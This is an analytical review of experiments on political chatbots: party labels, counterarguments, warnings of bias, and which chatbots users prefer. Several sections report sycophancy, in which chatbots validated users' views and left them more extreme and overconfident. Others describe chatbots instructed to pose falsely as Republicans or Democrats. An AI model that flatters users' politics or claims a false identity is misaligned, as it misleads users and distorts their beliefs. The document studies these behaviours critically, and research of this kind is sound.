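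This check drops people for what they noticed during the conversation, which undoes the random assignment. Almost everyone (96.5%) recognised agreement from their own party, but only 62.8% recognised disagreement from the other party and 53.6% from their own. People who notice a polite disagreement may differ from those who miss it, for example by caring more about the issue or disliking the other party more. The fall from 3.0 to 1.8 is also not much larger than the standard error of either estimate.

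The chatbots' instructions could also explain the result. Only the disagreeing chatbots were told to correct people's exaggerated sense of how far apart the parties are, with examples such as Republicans who accept that humans are changing the climate, so the two groups of chatbots differed in more than whether they agreed with the user. A Republican chatbot could have argued against waiting periods while assuring the user that Republicans are less extreme than she thinks. That reassurance could improve feelings even if the argument did nothing.

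The researchers added the passage because GPT-4.1 otherwise tended to be too accommodating, especially when it had to disagree with someone from its assigned party. It may still have been too accommodating with the passage, since nearly half of the people whose own-party chatbot was supposed to disagree with them did not think it had mostly disagreed. The researchers attributed this to its respectful tone. Before the experiment, one of them read 100 of the model's replies to simulated users and judged that 97 clearly followed the instructions, but that doesn't show that the model kept disagreeing through several exchanges with a real person.

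### The missing neutral group

The study had no control group that had a neutral conversation or none at all, so every figure in the table depends on the result for people whose own-party chatbot agreed with them. From before the conversation to after it, affective polarisation rose by 1.8 points in that group. It fell by 1.0 point when an own-party chatbot disagreed with people, by 3.0 points when an other-party chatbot agreed and by 0.9 points when an other-party chatbot disagreed.

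About two thirds of the apparent benefit of own-party disagreement therefore comes from the comparison group becoming more polarised. The full difference of about 3 points applies if the realistic alternative is a chatbot that flatters the user's party. If the alternative is not discussing politics at all, the benefit is probably closer to 1 point, though this estimate is rough because some of the change could be ordinary drift in survey answers.

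### Whether anyone changed their mind

Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversations did not change participants' own positions. None of the three groups differed clearly from the comparison group in how extreme their positions became.

Comparing groups one at a time can hide a small effect, however. The two disagreeing chatbots can be set against the two agreeing ones, using the last row of the table:

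$$\frac{(-1.37)+(-0.71)}{2}-\frac{0+1.05}{2}\approx-1.6$$

By this calculation, disagreement left people about 1.6 points more moderate than agreement did. The standard error, estimated from the published figures, is about 0.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some of the difference may be because agreeing chatbots made people more extreme. On topics other than the economy, people ended up 2.8 points more moderate when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them than when it agreed, and this result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It is one of many subgroup results, but it is consistent with arguments having a small effect.

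The experiment provides much weaker evidence on whether an argument persuades better when it seems to come from the user's own party. People were 0.7 points more moderate after an own-party chatbot disagreed with them than after an other-party chatbot did, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. But when each disagreeing chatbot is compared with the agreeing one from the same party, disagreement made people 1.8 points more moderate for the other party and 1.4 points for their own. With about 500 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between labels only if it was larger than about 2.4 points, which is more than the whole effect of disagreeing.

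It was also a hard test for any argument, because the researchers told the chatbot to keep its replies short and participants had chosen the issue they cared about most. The British conversations that moved opinions by around ten points were longer and contained many more facts.

### What remained after a month

By the follow-up survey, which the earliest participants took nearly two months later, the differences in affective polarisation had shrunk to between 0.6 and 1.7 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

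Only one effect was still statistically significant after correction. People whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as 3.9 points further from their own party on the issue, but no closer to the other party. This was the experiment's most durable result, and few people would choose it as the goal of such a chatbot.

The agreeing opponent may also have had a lasting effect. Perceived polarisation was still 3.6 points lower in that group than in the comparison group, a little over a third of the original effect. The paper's supplement describes this effect as durable, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the main text does not count it.

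The researchers call the immediate effect of the agreeing opponent substantial because a two-point change in affective polarisation matches about three years of the national trend. At that rate, a five-point drop would undo roughly eight years. But unlike the national trend, which has persisted, this change had mostly disappeared within two months.

### Whether the label was true

Perceived polarisation fell by almost 10 points when a chatbot speaking for the other party agreed with the participant, but this is an improvement only if the new perception is more accurate. The chatbot always claimed to give the view of "many" Republicans or Democrats, whatever the participant had written. Many Republicans may well accept background checks, but far fewer would back a ban on all handguns, and the chatbot would still have told a Democrat who wanted that ban that many Republicans agreed.

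Participants seem to have noticed, since on average they rated both surprising chatbots below the midpoint for how accurately each represented its party's views, and both predictable ones above it. The researchers did not compare anyone's perceptions with the parties' real positions, so the experiment can't show how often the conversations corrected misperceptions or created them. A developer could avoid the problem by letting the chatbot cite only agreement that surveys have found, but this would rule out the agreeing opponent on any issue where the parties are far apart.

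### A party label on a single reply

Users may reply to a counterargument as well as change their opinions or feelings, and a party label could affect how constructive their replies are. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) compared the effect of a label with the effects of evidence, tone and openness to compromise.

In the summer of 2023, researchers asked supporters of the main parties in the United States and Britain to imagine posting on social media about an issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 wrote a counterargument to each post, which the researchers presented as a reply from another user. They independently varied four features of the reply: whether it was respectful or mocking ("Utter nonsense"), whether it gave evidence or only expressed emotion, whether it signalled openness to compromise, and whether it opened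 by identifying the writer with one party ("As a Republican"), the other party or no party.

Three people coded each participant's written response. A high-quality response either gave a clear reason for the writer's position or showed willingness to compromise, and contained no disrespect or partisan attacks. The table shows how each feature changed the share of high-quality responses among 3,303 people.

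| Feature of the counterargument | Increase in high-quality responses |
|---|---|
| Respectful, not mocking | 9 percentage points |
| Evidence, not emotion | 6 |
| Open to compromise, not closed | 5 |
| No party label, compared with either party's label | 4 to 5 |

The estimated share was 47% with all four features and 24% with none. Among the roughly 150 people who received each of these exact combinations, the shares were 47% and 29%.

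The researchers describe the effect of partisanship as weak. This fits their results on which party the label names better than their results on leaving it out. People responded about equally well to their own party and the other one, although the other party's label provoked more partisan attacks. They responded slightly better to someone who mentioned neither party, and leaving out the label helped almost as much as signalling openness to compromise, which the researchers count among the features that matter. This benefit is less certain than the other three, because it disappeared when the researchers accepted weaker reasons as good enough.

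None of the four features changed people's positions on the issue or how certain they were. In the University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025), Anne Rasmussen says, "We see no signs that people change their minds". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that no version of the reply changed people's views detectably more than another. Everyone received a reply that disagreed with them, so there was no comparison group to show whether disagreement itself had an effect.

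The versions with evidence did no better than replies that expressed anger or sadness without giving a reason. This is a much weaker test of whether facts persuade than a nine-minute conversation, because the evidence took up only a sentence or two and participants already had strong views on the issue. Evidence and respect did make people more willing to accept that others could have valid reasons for disagreeing, but the party label did not.

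Affective polarisation was slightly lower when the counterargument came from the participant's own party than when it came from the other party or had no label, but this result is only suggestive after correction for multiple tests. In Kim and colleagues' full sample, own-party and other-party disagreement had almost identical effects on affective polarisation. Together, the two experiments provide little evidence that disagreement reduces affective polarisation more when it carries an own-party label.

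Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the person who had replied. The party label affected how extreme that person seemed, but not how well informed, open-minded or constructive. The researchers think the label tells people little more once they know someone's position on an issue, which may be why it matters less than one might expect. For example, a user who reads a chatbot's argument against waiting periods has probably guessed "Republican" before the chatbot mentions a party.

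### Writing like a party without naming it

A chatbot could also try to sound like the user's party without claiming to belong to it. It might tell a Republican that waiting periods respect law and order, and a Democrat that they protect vulnerable women. Earlier research suggests that people are more easily persuaded by someone who seems similar to them and by arguments that appeal to their side's values.

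Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts*, tested a technique they call partisan role-play on 4,955 Democrats and Republicans. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 190 words for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged. For some messages, the researchers told it to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican but avoid cues that would openly reveal the party, while for others they told it only to persuade.

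Writing in the language of the reader's party gave no significant advantage overall:

| Advantage of the reader's own party's language | Messages for the claim | Messages against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Over the other party's language | 1.7 points (p = 0.11) | 0.6 points (p = 0.60) |
| Over no role-play | 1.2 points (p = 0.26) | −1.3 points (p = 0.24) |

The comparison with ordinary messages is more useful for a developer, and in that comparison the small gain and small loss cancel out. But the estimates are imprecise. For messages in favour of a claim, language from the reader's own party could plausibly be almost 4 points better than language from the other party.

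Two of the six messages were clearly more persuasive in the language of the reader's own party than in the other party's, by 4.3 points for the argument that elections are rigged and 3.7 points for the argument against vaccine mandates. But the argument against vaccine mandates did no better in the language of the reader's own party than without role-play, so its advantage must come mainly from the other party's language making the message less persuasive. The argument that elections are rigged did 2.6 points better in the language of the reader's own party than without role-play, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction. Imitating the other party may therefore reduce a message's persuasiveness more than imitating the reader's own party increases it.

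Readers correctly identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have imitated the parties badly. The model also had to argue for positions that its assigned party usually rejects, and many readers probably guessed the party from the position. The experiment therefore tested a weak cue, and the researchers accept that naming the party might have had a larger effect. Readers also saw only one short message on each of the three issues, and many already agreed with what it argued.

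### Labels, language and arguments

None of the three experiments found the large own-party advantage that motivated reasoning predicts. Their results fit better with the earlier finding that party cues and arguments have separate effects that add up. But they are not strong evidence that labels make no difference to persuasion. The arguments barely moved anyone in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so there was little effect for a label to block. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues gave every participant a counterargument, so their experiment can't show whether the counterarguments had any effect that a label could block.

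A more persuasive chatbot would make a better test and require fewer participants. If answers varied between people as much as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, detecting a one-point difference between two labels would take about 2,400 people per label. If a long, factual conversation moved people by ten points and the other party's label halved that, the difference would be five points, and about 100 people per label would be enough. Researchers would also need a group with no label and a group that talked about something else.

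Until someone runs that experiment, a chatbot meant to change opinions on policy is probably better off without a party label. No study has shown that a label makes its arguments more persuasive, and people respond a little more constructively without one. The chatbot also has no party, so a label would be false and users may resent it. Even without a label, users can still infer a party from the chatbot's arguments or suspect the AI itself of bias.

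A chatbot meant to improve feelings between the parties has to mention them, because users are unlikely to think better of Republicans after a conversation that never brings Republicans to mind. The chatbot that posed as a member of the other party and agreed with the user improved feelings most, but it gave up the counterargument. Another result may suggest a compromise, although it is the one Kim and colleagues distrust most. When a chatbot posing as a Republican or Democrat argued against users and also tried to correct exaggerated ideas about the parties, users felt 2.3 points warmer towards the other side than the comparison group did. A chatbot could do both without pretending to be anyone, by arguing against a waiting period and then reporting accurately which gun laws many Republicans support.

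## Testing what happens when users think the AI favours the other party

Users may think a chatbot is partisan even if it never mentions a party, perhaps because they have heard a politician call AI "woke" or seen its maker's chief executive beside a president they dislike. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether such a reputation makes a chatbot less persuasive. Unlike the experiments with party labels, theirs had a large persuasive effect that suspicion could reduce.

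### How chatbots acquired a political reputation

According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, political bias in AI first drew public attention when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and America's Founding Fathers. Conservatives blamed the technology industry's "woke" agenda. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and complained of "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Only models that federal agencies buy must follow the order's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", but the order's title and publicity could make any chatbot user suspect a liberal bias.

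Democrats' suspicions have more to do with the people who run the companies. Brookings mentions Mark Zuckerberg's apology for "too much censorship" at Meta, the plaque on a gold base that Apple's Tim Cook gave Trump, and Elon Musk's period of power in the federal government. DiGiuseppe and Robison add the AI industry's growing campaign donations and "QuitGPT", a left-wing campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

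A few chatbots are partisan by design. When the Brookings researchers asked chatbots to rate the two parties from 0 to 100, Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. Truth Search, the chatbot on Trump's Truth Social, cited conservative sources but scored left of centre on two political quizzes.

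Tests of political slant also make headlines, even when they don't resemble ordinary use. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* makes a similar complaint about a widely shared Washington Post test that limited answers to 30 words. It found that ChatGPT usually presented both sides when given realistic questions.

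People also see a slant when they don't know which company's model they are reading. In *Measuring Perceived Slant* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), more than 10,000 Americans compared 24 models' answers to 30 political questions without knowing which model had written which, and made 180,126 judgements. On 18 of the questions, Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed that nearly all the models leaned left, according to Stanford GSB. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that people rated Musk's Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025. The owner's politics are therefore a poor guide to how people will judge a model's answers.

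Instructing LLMs to be neutral made their answers seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). But a counterarguing chatbot can't be fully neutral, because it has to take a side. A Republican who hears it argue for stricter gun laws can't tell that it would have argued against them with a Democrat.

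### The experiment with warnings

DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen.

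Participants chose between the misconception and an opposing statement, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Only those who agreed at least moderately with the misconception qualified. GPT-4.1, instructed not to make up evidence, tried to persuade them of the economists' view in a three-round conversation. They then answered the same questions again. Anyone who switched to the opposing statement scored 0 for agreement with the misconception.

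Just before the conversation, the researchers randomly showed each participant one of four screens:

- no information about bias
- a general warning that AI companies try to reduce bias but don't entirely succeed
- a light partisan warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side and might bias its answers
- a strong partisan warning, which added details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party

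In the strong warning, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party. The researchers used only true facts and authentic photographs, so a campaigner could turn either party against the same chatbot without inventing anything about Altman.

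The table shows how far agreement with the misconception fell. The figure for the general warning is an estimate from the published regression.

| Screen before the conversation | Change in agreement (scale from 0 to 4) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | −1.20 | |
| General warning | about −1.17 | about 2% |
| Light partisan warning | −0.93 | 23% |
| Strong partisan warning | −0.86 | 28% |

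The headline figure is the difference between the first and last rows, as a share of the change without a warning:

$$\frac{1.20-0.86}{1.20}\approx 0.28$$

The strong warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, with a margin of error from 16 to 40%. Even at the top of that range, ChatGPT kept 60% of its influence on people who had just read that it was biased against them.

The strong warning reduced complete changes of mind a little more, by about a third. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants fully reversed their view, meaning that they either stopped agreeing with the misconception or switched to the economists' statement. After the strong warning, 22.1% did.

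The general warning told people not to treat the chatbot's answers as "definitive sources of truth", but it had almost no effect. Suggesting that the chatbot was biased against the participant's own side did reduce persuasion. The details about Altman added little, since the light and strong warnings differed by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance.

The strong warning probably reduced ChatGPT's real influence by more than 28%. The researchers selected people who agreed with a misconception, so regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the change. Every group talked to ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show how much. If regression accounted for 0.3 points in each group, the conversation itself moved people by 0.90 points rather than 1.20 without a warning, and by 0.56 after the strong one, a reduction of 38%. The difference between the groups would still be 0.34 points.

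Two other features of the experiment may hide part of the effect. Afterwards, between 20 and 24% of participants could not correctly recall whether they had read about a bias, or which one. Some people in the unwarned group also already suspected ChatGPT of bias, so not everyone in the comparison group trusted it.

### Suspicious users argued more

In the group that saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to suspect that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both partisan warnings raised suspicion among Democrats and Republicans, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The strong warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasiveness somewhat more among Democrats than among Republicans, perhaps because Democrats had trusted it more, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.40).

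DiGiuseppe and Robison expected that suspicious users might stop making an effort, dismiss what the chatbot wrote, or argue back. To test this, they counted the words each person wrote and had GPT-5 mini compare pairs of transcripts, choosing the more argumentative user in each pair and, in a separate run, the more dismissive one. They calculated a score for each transcript from about 30 comparisons.

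People who read the strong warning wrote and argued more than those who read no warning. They showed little sign of becoming more dismissive or losing interest. The researchers think this best fits motivated reasoning, in which people defend their party's side against a source they associate with the other party.

Other results fit that account less well. If people were defending their party, the warnings should have had the largest effect on strong partisans, people who most disliked the other party, and people whose misconception matched their own party's position. The researchers found no clear differences between these groups and other participants, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest ones.

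A simpler explanation is caution, since anyone who learns that an adviser may be giving slanted information has good reason to demand better evidence, whatever their party. The experiment can't distinguish this caution from party loyalty, because nobody read that ChatGPT was biased towards their own party. If that warning had reduced persuasion just as much, caution would be the better explanation. The extra arguing doesn't show which explanation is right either, since people who are less convinced have more to argue about.

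Whatever the motive, this is the clearest evidence so far that suspicion of a source can make its arguments less persuasive. It is consistent with Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's findings about party leaders' positions, because their participants had no particular reason to distrust whoever wrote the argument.

This finding is harder to reconcile with the experiments on party labels, which found no clear disadvantage for the other party's label. Those experiments could easily have missed a 28% loss, but an open viewpoint may also do less damage than a hidden one. A chatbot that says it speaks for many Republicans is open about its side, whereas the warnings described a supposedly neutral chatbot with a hidden bias.

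Compared with the unwarned group, people who read the strong warning also found the chatbot less persuasive (by 0.31 standard deviations) and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20). Their general trust in chatbots was also lower, but by less (0.10).

DiGiuseppe and Robison acknowledge that they tested one short conversation with one family of models. They also chose topics on which economists largely agree. On gun laws, where users can guess which party an argument belongs to, a warning of bias might reduce persuasion more because the argument seems to confirm the warning. It might also have less effect if people already discount the argument as partisan.

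### When an AI label helps

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way, because people were more open to an opposing message when they thought an AI had written it. Across four experiments in *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) gave about 2,100 people messages that argued against their views. Everyone in a given experiment read the same message, but the researchers attributed it either to an AI or to a human source.

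The first two experiments used a message about universal healthcare. One compared ChatGPT with another participant, and the other compared it with an expert on the topic. The table gives average ratings, where higher numbers mean more of each quality.

| | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
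| Trying to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

More surprisingly, people thought ChatGPT was better informed than an expert, and they were much less likely to think it wanted to change their minds. In Walsh's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (2025), Tormala explains that when the other side argues with us, we tend to assume they are uninformed, biased and only trying to win.

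The third experiment attributed a message about vaccination to either Google's chatbot Bard or a social media influencer. People who thought Bard had written it felt more receptive to the opposing view and were more willing to share the message and look for more information. The fourth attributed a message about gun control to either PaLM 2 (another Google model) or an advocacy group. People again felt more receptive when they thought the source was an AI. They also rated those on the other side of the issue more warmly, at 40.5 degrees on a feeling thermometer, compared with 36.0 when the message was attributed to the advocacy group.

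However, influencers and advocacy groups are easy for an AI to outperform. An advocacy group exists to persuade people, so the 4.5-degree difference may come from the group making readers colder rather than the AI making them warmer. The experiment had no unlabelled message for comparison, so we can't tell which.

People can also feel receptive without changing their minds. Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary, and a direct test of persuasion found no benefit. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Messages that readers thought an AI had written moved opinions about 1 point less than those they thought a person had written, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.27). An AI label may therefore make people more willing to hear an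 opposing argument without making the argument more convincing. But the experiment tested readers in general, so it might have missed a benefit limited to people who disagreed with the message.

### Why a partisan AI loses the advantage

The two sets of results are compatible because an AI label weakens the reader's belief that the source has a motive, while a warning of bias strengthens it. When an advocacy group sends someone an argument against a waiting period for guns, the reader already knows the group's motive. If the same argument seems to come from an AI, the reader sees no obvious motive to object to and has only the argument to consider, unless they have been warned that the AI favours the other party.

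Lu and colleagues found some statistical evidence for the first half of this explanation in the vaccination experiment. People's beliefs about the AI's bias, knowledge and intent to persuade partly accounted for their greater receptiveness to it. This evidence is weaker than a direct test because the researchers did not vary those beliefs separately. DiGiuseppe and Robison come closer to a direct test of the role of bias.

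The experiments also differ in that Lu and colleagues compared an AI with people, while DiGiuseppe and Robison compared an AI suspected of partisan bias with one that was not. A Democrat might still be more open to a chatbot that seems to favour Republicans than to a Republican advocacy group. Researchers could test this by attributing the same argument to a neutral AI, a partisan AI, a neutral person and a partisan person, then measuring how far readers' opinions move.

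Supplying facts may help a chatbot persuade people who doubt its neutrality, because people can learn a fact from a source they think is biased. For example, a voter might accept a crime figure from a politician they dislike after checking where it came from. This may be why ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect, although DiGiuseppe and Robison did not vary how many facts it supplied.

### Whether the neutral reputation will last

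Lu and colleagues probably ran their experiments in an earlier period, when people trusted chatbots more. Google renamed Bard in early 2024, well before the executive order against "woke" AI. By the end of 2025, most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group still had no strong opinion about chatbots' political bias, but Republicans were already more suspicious than Democrats.

Americans trust AI more to be accurate than to be unbiased. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens in spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information. For making unbiased decisions, 32% trusted it that much and 56% had little or no trust in it. The question covered every kind of bias, including bias by race or sex, so the result doesn't show how many people suspect political bias. It is also compatible with the results of Lu and colleagues, because people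 may trust influencers and advocacy groups even less.

Republicans think better of AI companies than Democrats do, and the gap is growing, despite complaints from the right about "woke" answers. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. A Republican might therefore think well of OpenAI but suspect that ChatGPT's answers lean left, while a Democrat might have no objection to the answers but distrust the company. However, a reputation score measures general regard, and someone can dislike a company for its data centres or its effect on jobs without thinking its chatbot is biased.

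Not every company divides Republicans and Democrats this way. Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties, even though the company had publicly clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models. A developer who wants both parties to listen could therefore benefit from choosing a model whose maker both parties view similarly, or from not displaying the maker's name. That would not help if users notice a slant in the answers themselves, as they did when Westwood and colleagues concealed which model had written them.

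In the invented gun-law example, a counterarguing chatbot moves each party half a point and shrinks the partisan gap from 5 points to 4. If everyone suspected the chatbot of favouring the other party and its effect fell by 28%, each party would move 0.36 points and the gap would be 4.28. If only Republicans were suspicious, Democrats would still move half a point and the gap would be 4.14. The chatbot would still bring the parties closer in both cases. But the 28% reduction came from a single screen of text, and years of hearing that AI belongs to the other party could weaken the effect more.

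If only one party's supporters distrust the chatbot, researchers could also mistake that distrust for stubbornness about the issue. They could check for this by asking participants before the conversation which party they think the chatbot favours. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked afterwards, when the chatbot's arguments could already have influenced the answers.

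## Finding out whether people accept a chatbot that disagrees

In most experiments so far, researchers decided which chatbot each participant would talk to. At home, someone who tires of a chatbot's counterarguments can tell it to stop or switch to another chatbot. A chatbot that disagrees with its users could therefore narrow the partisan gap in a trial but have little effect outside it.

### How users' choices could cancel the effect

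In the gun-law example, Democrats start at 8 and Republicans at 3. A counterarguing chatbot moves each party half a point towards the other, so the gap falls from 5 to 4, but only if everyone uses it. Suppose instead that a share $a$ of each party accepts the challenge and moves $o$ points towards the other party, while everyone else moves $s$ points away after talking to a chatbot that agrees with them. The new gap is

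$$G' = G - 2\,[a\,o - (1-a)\,s]$$

The table shows the result if one person in five accepts the challenge and moves half a point.

| What the other four in five do | How far they move away from the other party | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|
| Don't discuss politics with a chatbot | 0 | 4.8 |
| Use a weakly persuasive agreeing chatbot | 0.125 | 5 |
| Use an agreeing chatbot as persuasive as the counterarguing one | 0.5 | 5.6 |

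An agreeing chatbot cancels the effect by moving people only an eighth of a point. In the last row, the counterarguing chatbot still helps, because the gap would have grown to 6 if nobody had used it. But a researcher who had seen only the trial would have predicted a gap of 4.

People who accept a chatbot that disagrees with them may also differ from those who refuse. They might be already too moderate to become much less polarised, or unusually open to argument, so the average effect in a trial may not apply to them.

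Researchers could measure this by randomly choosing who is offered a counterarguing chatbot, rather than who talks to one. Half the participants would have the chatbot among their options, and the researchers would compare everyone in that half, including people who never opened it, with everyone in the other half. The trial would have to be very large. If only a fifth of people offered the chatbot use it, the average effect is a fifth of what it would be if everyone did, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many participants.

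### Agreeing and disagreeing chatbots compared

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on how chatbots that agree or disagree with users affect their opinions and which chatbots people prefer. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one group's chatbot to validate their views on gun control, and another's to question those views and open people up to other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with a default chatbot, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation.

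The second experiment, with 1,019 people, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that agreed with people raised the extremity of their attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. A chatbot that disagreed made people less certain and lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The default chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers but fits Hewitt and colleagues' results.

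If both extremity figures are relative to the control group, they give a rough break-even point for a population that uses only these two chatbots:

$$a^* = \frac{2.68}{2.68+2.28} \approx 0.54$$

So about 54% of people would have to choose the disagreeing chatbot just to keep average extremity unchanged. That many are unlikely to, since participants consistently preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to interact with them.

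Participants also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, although both kinds had instructions to take a side. The perceived bias could weaken the counterarguments, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings did, and also put people off.

The third experiment varied whether the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots supplied facts. When the chatbots gave facts, the agreeing one left people more extreme than the disagreeing one, but without facts there was no difference. Enjoyment depended on validation rather than facts. If one-sided facts change opinions and validation makes a conversation pleasant, a chatbot might keep its users by validating them while giving them facts from the other side. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot came close to this, and people were more willing to talk to it again than to the blunt one, but their experiment didn't include a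 chatbot that agreed with people.

### What people choose when they have a choice

The most precise figure on which chatbot people choose comes from personal advice. In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans each described a situation in their own life and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their view, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. 54.6% of participants picked the affirming chatbot when asked which they would most want to continue with.

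The published test statistic implies that the other two chatbots got 25% and about 20%, but it doesn't show which got the larger share. The one-in-five figure in the gun-law example is therefore not absurdly pessimistic. People who picked the affirming chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenger more often called its advice the most objective.

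The same researchers also had people discuss personal topics with an assigned chatbot over three weeks. About 84% completed all 12 sessions, and dropout did not differ significantly between the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots. People will apparently tolerate a challenging chatbot for three weeks if they are paid, even though few would choose it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied disputes between people, such as quarrels with friends. Their results are relevant to politics only because they show what companies stand to gain from chatbots that agree with users. In the 2025 version of the paper, people who used an agreeing AI rated themselves about half a point more likely to return to it, trusted it more and thought its answers were better. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, is quoted in Fortune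 as saying that tone made no difference to the results when the content stayed the same. If that also holds for politics, a polite tone will not be enough to make a counterargument popular.

Political conversations may be somewhat different, because people do not seem to set out to avoid opposing views. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* describes three online studies of political exchanges with ChatGPT. When participants wrote their own prompts, the researchers found little sign that they were looking for agreement and none that they were avoiding disagreement. A preference for agreement appeared once people saw answers. In an experiment with 970 people, answers that contradicted participants' views seemed the least credible to them and made them seek out information they agreed with. In another experiment, with 495 people, those who saw previews of ChatGPT's arguments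 chose more that supported their views than opposed them.

A counterargument could drive away a user who arrived with an open question. That user could easily switch to a chatbot that shares their politics, since some, such as Gab's Arya, are partisan by design. If users sort themselves this way, the chatbots could also become more politically divided, as copies of a model did when Törnberg and colleagues trained them on feedback from opposite parties.

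### What companies tell their models to do

Most people never choose a political chatbot at all and use whatever their usual one does by default. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI promises to keep ChatGPT objective by default and the user in control. It counts five things as bias:

- dismissing the user's view, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the user's political stance
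- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist, unless the user asked for one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

By this standard, a chatbot that echoes the user is biased, but so is one that argues against her without being asked.

OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5's answers were close to objective when the wording was neutral or mild. When the wording was emotionally charged, its answers were moderately biased, and some amplified the user's slant. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any political bias, but that figure counts all answers, few of which concern politics.

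OpenAI has had similar aims for some time. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. An early version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists headings from a later version, including instructions to assume an objective point of view and not to be sycophantic.

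Anthropic has similar aims for Claude. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), it says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour, and to help people reach their own conclusions without steering them. It repeats this instruction in the system prompt for every conversation on Claude.ai. Anthropic tests its models with prompts from across the political spectrum, and a model scores badly if it defends one position at length but gives the opposing one a single sentence. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% on these tests.

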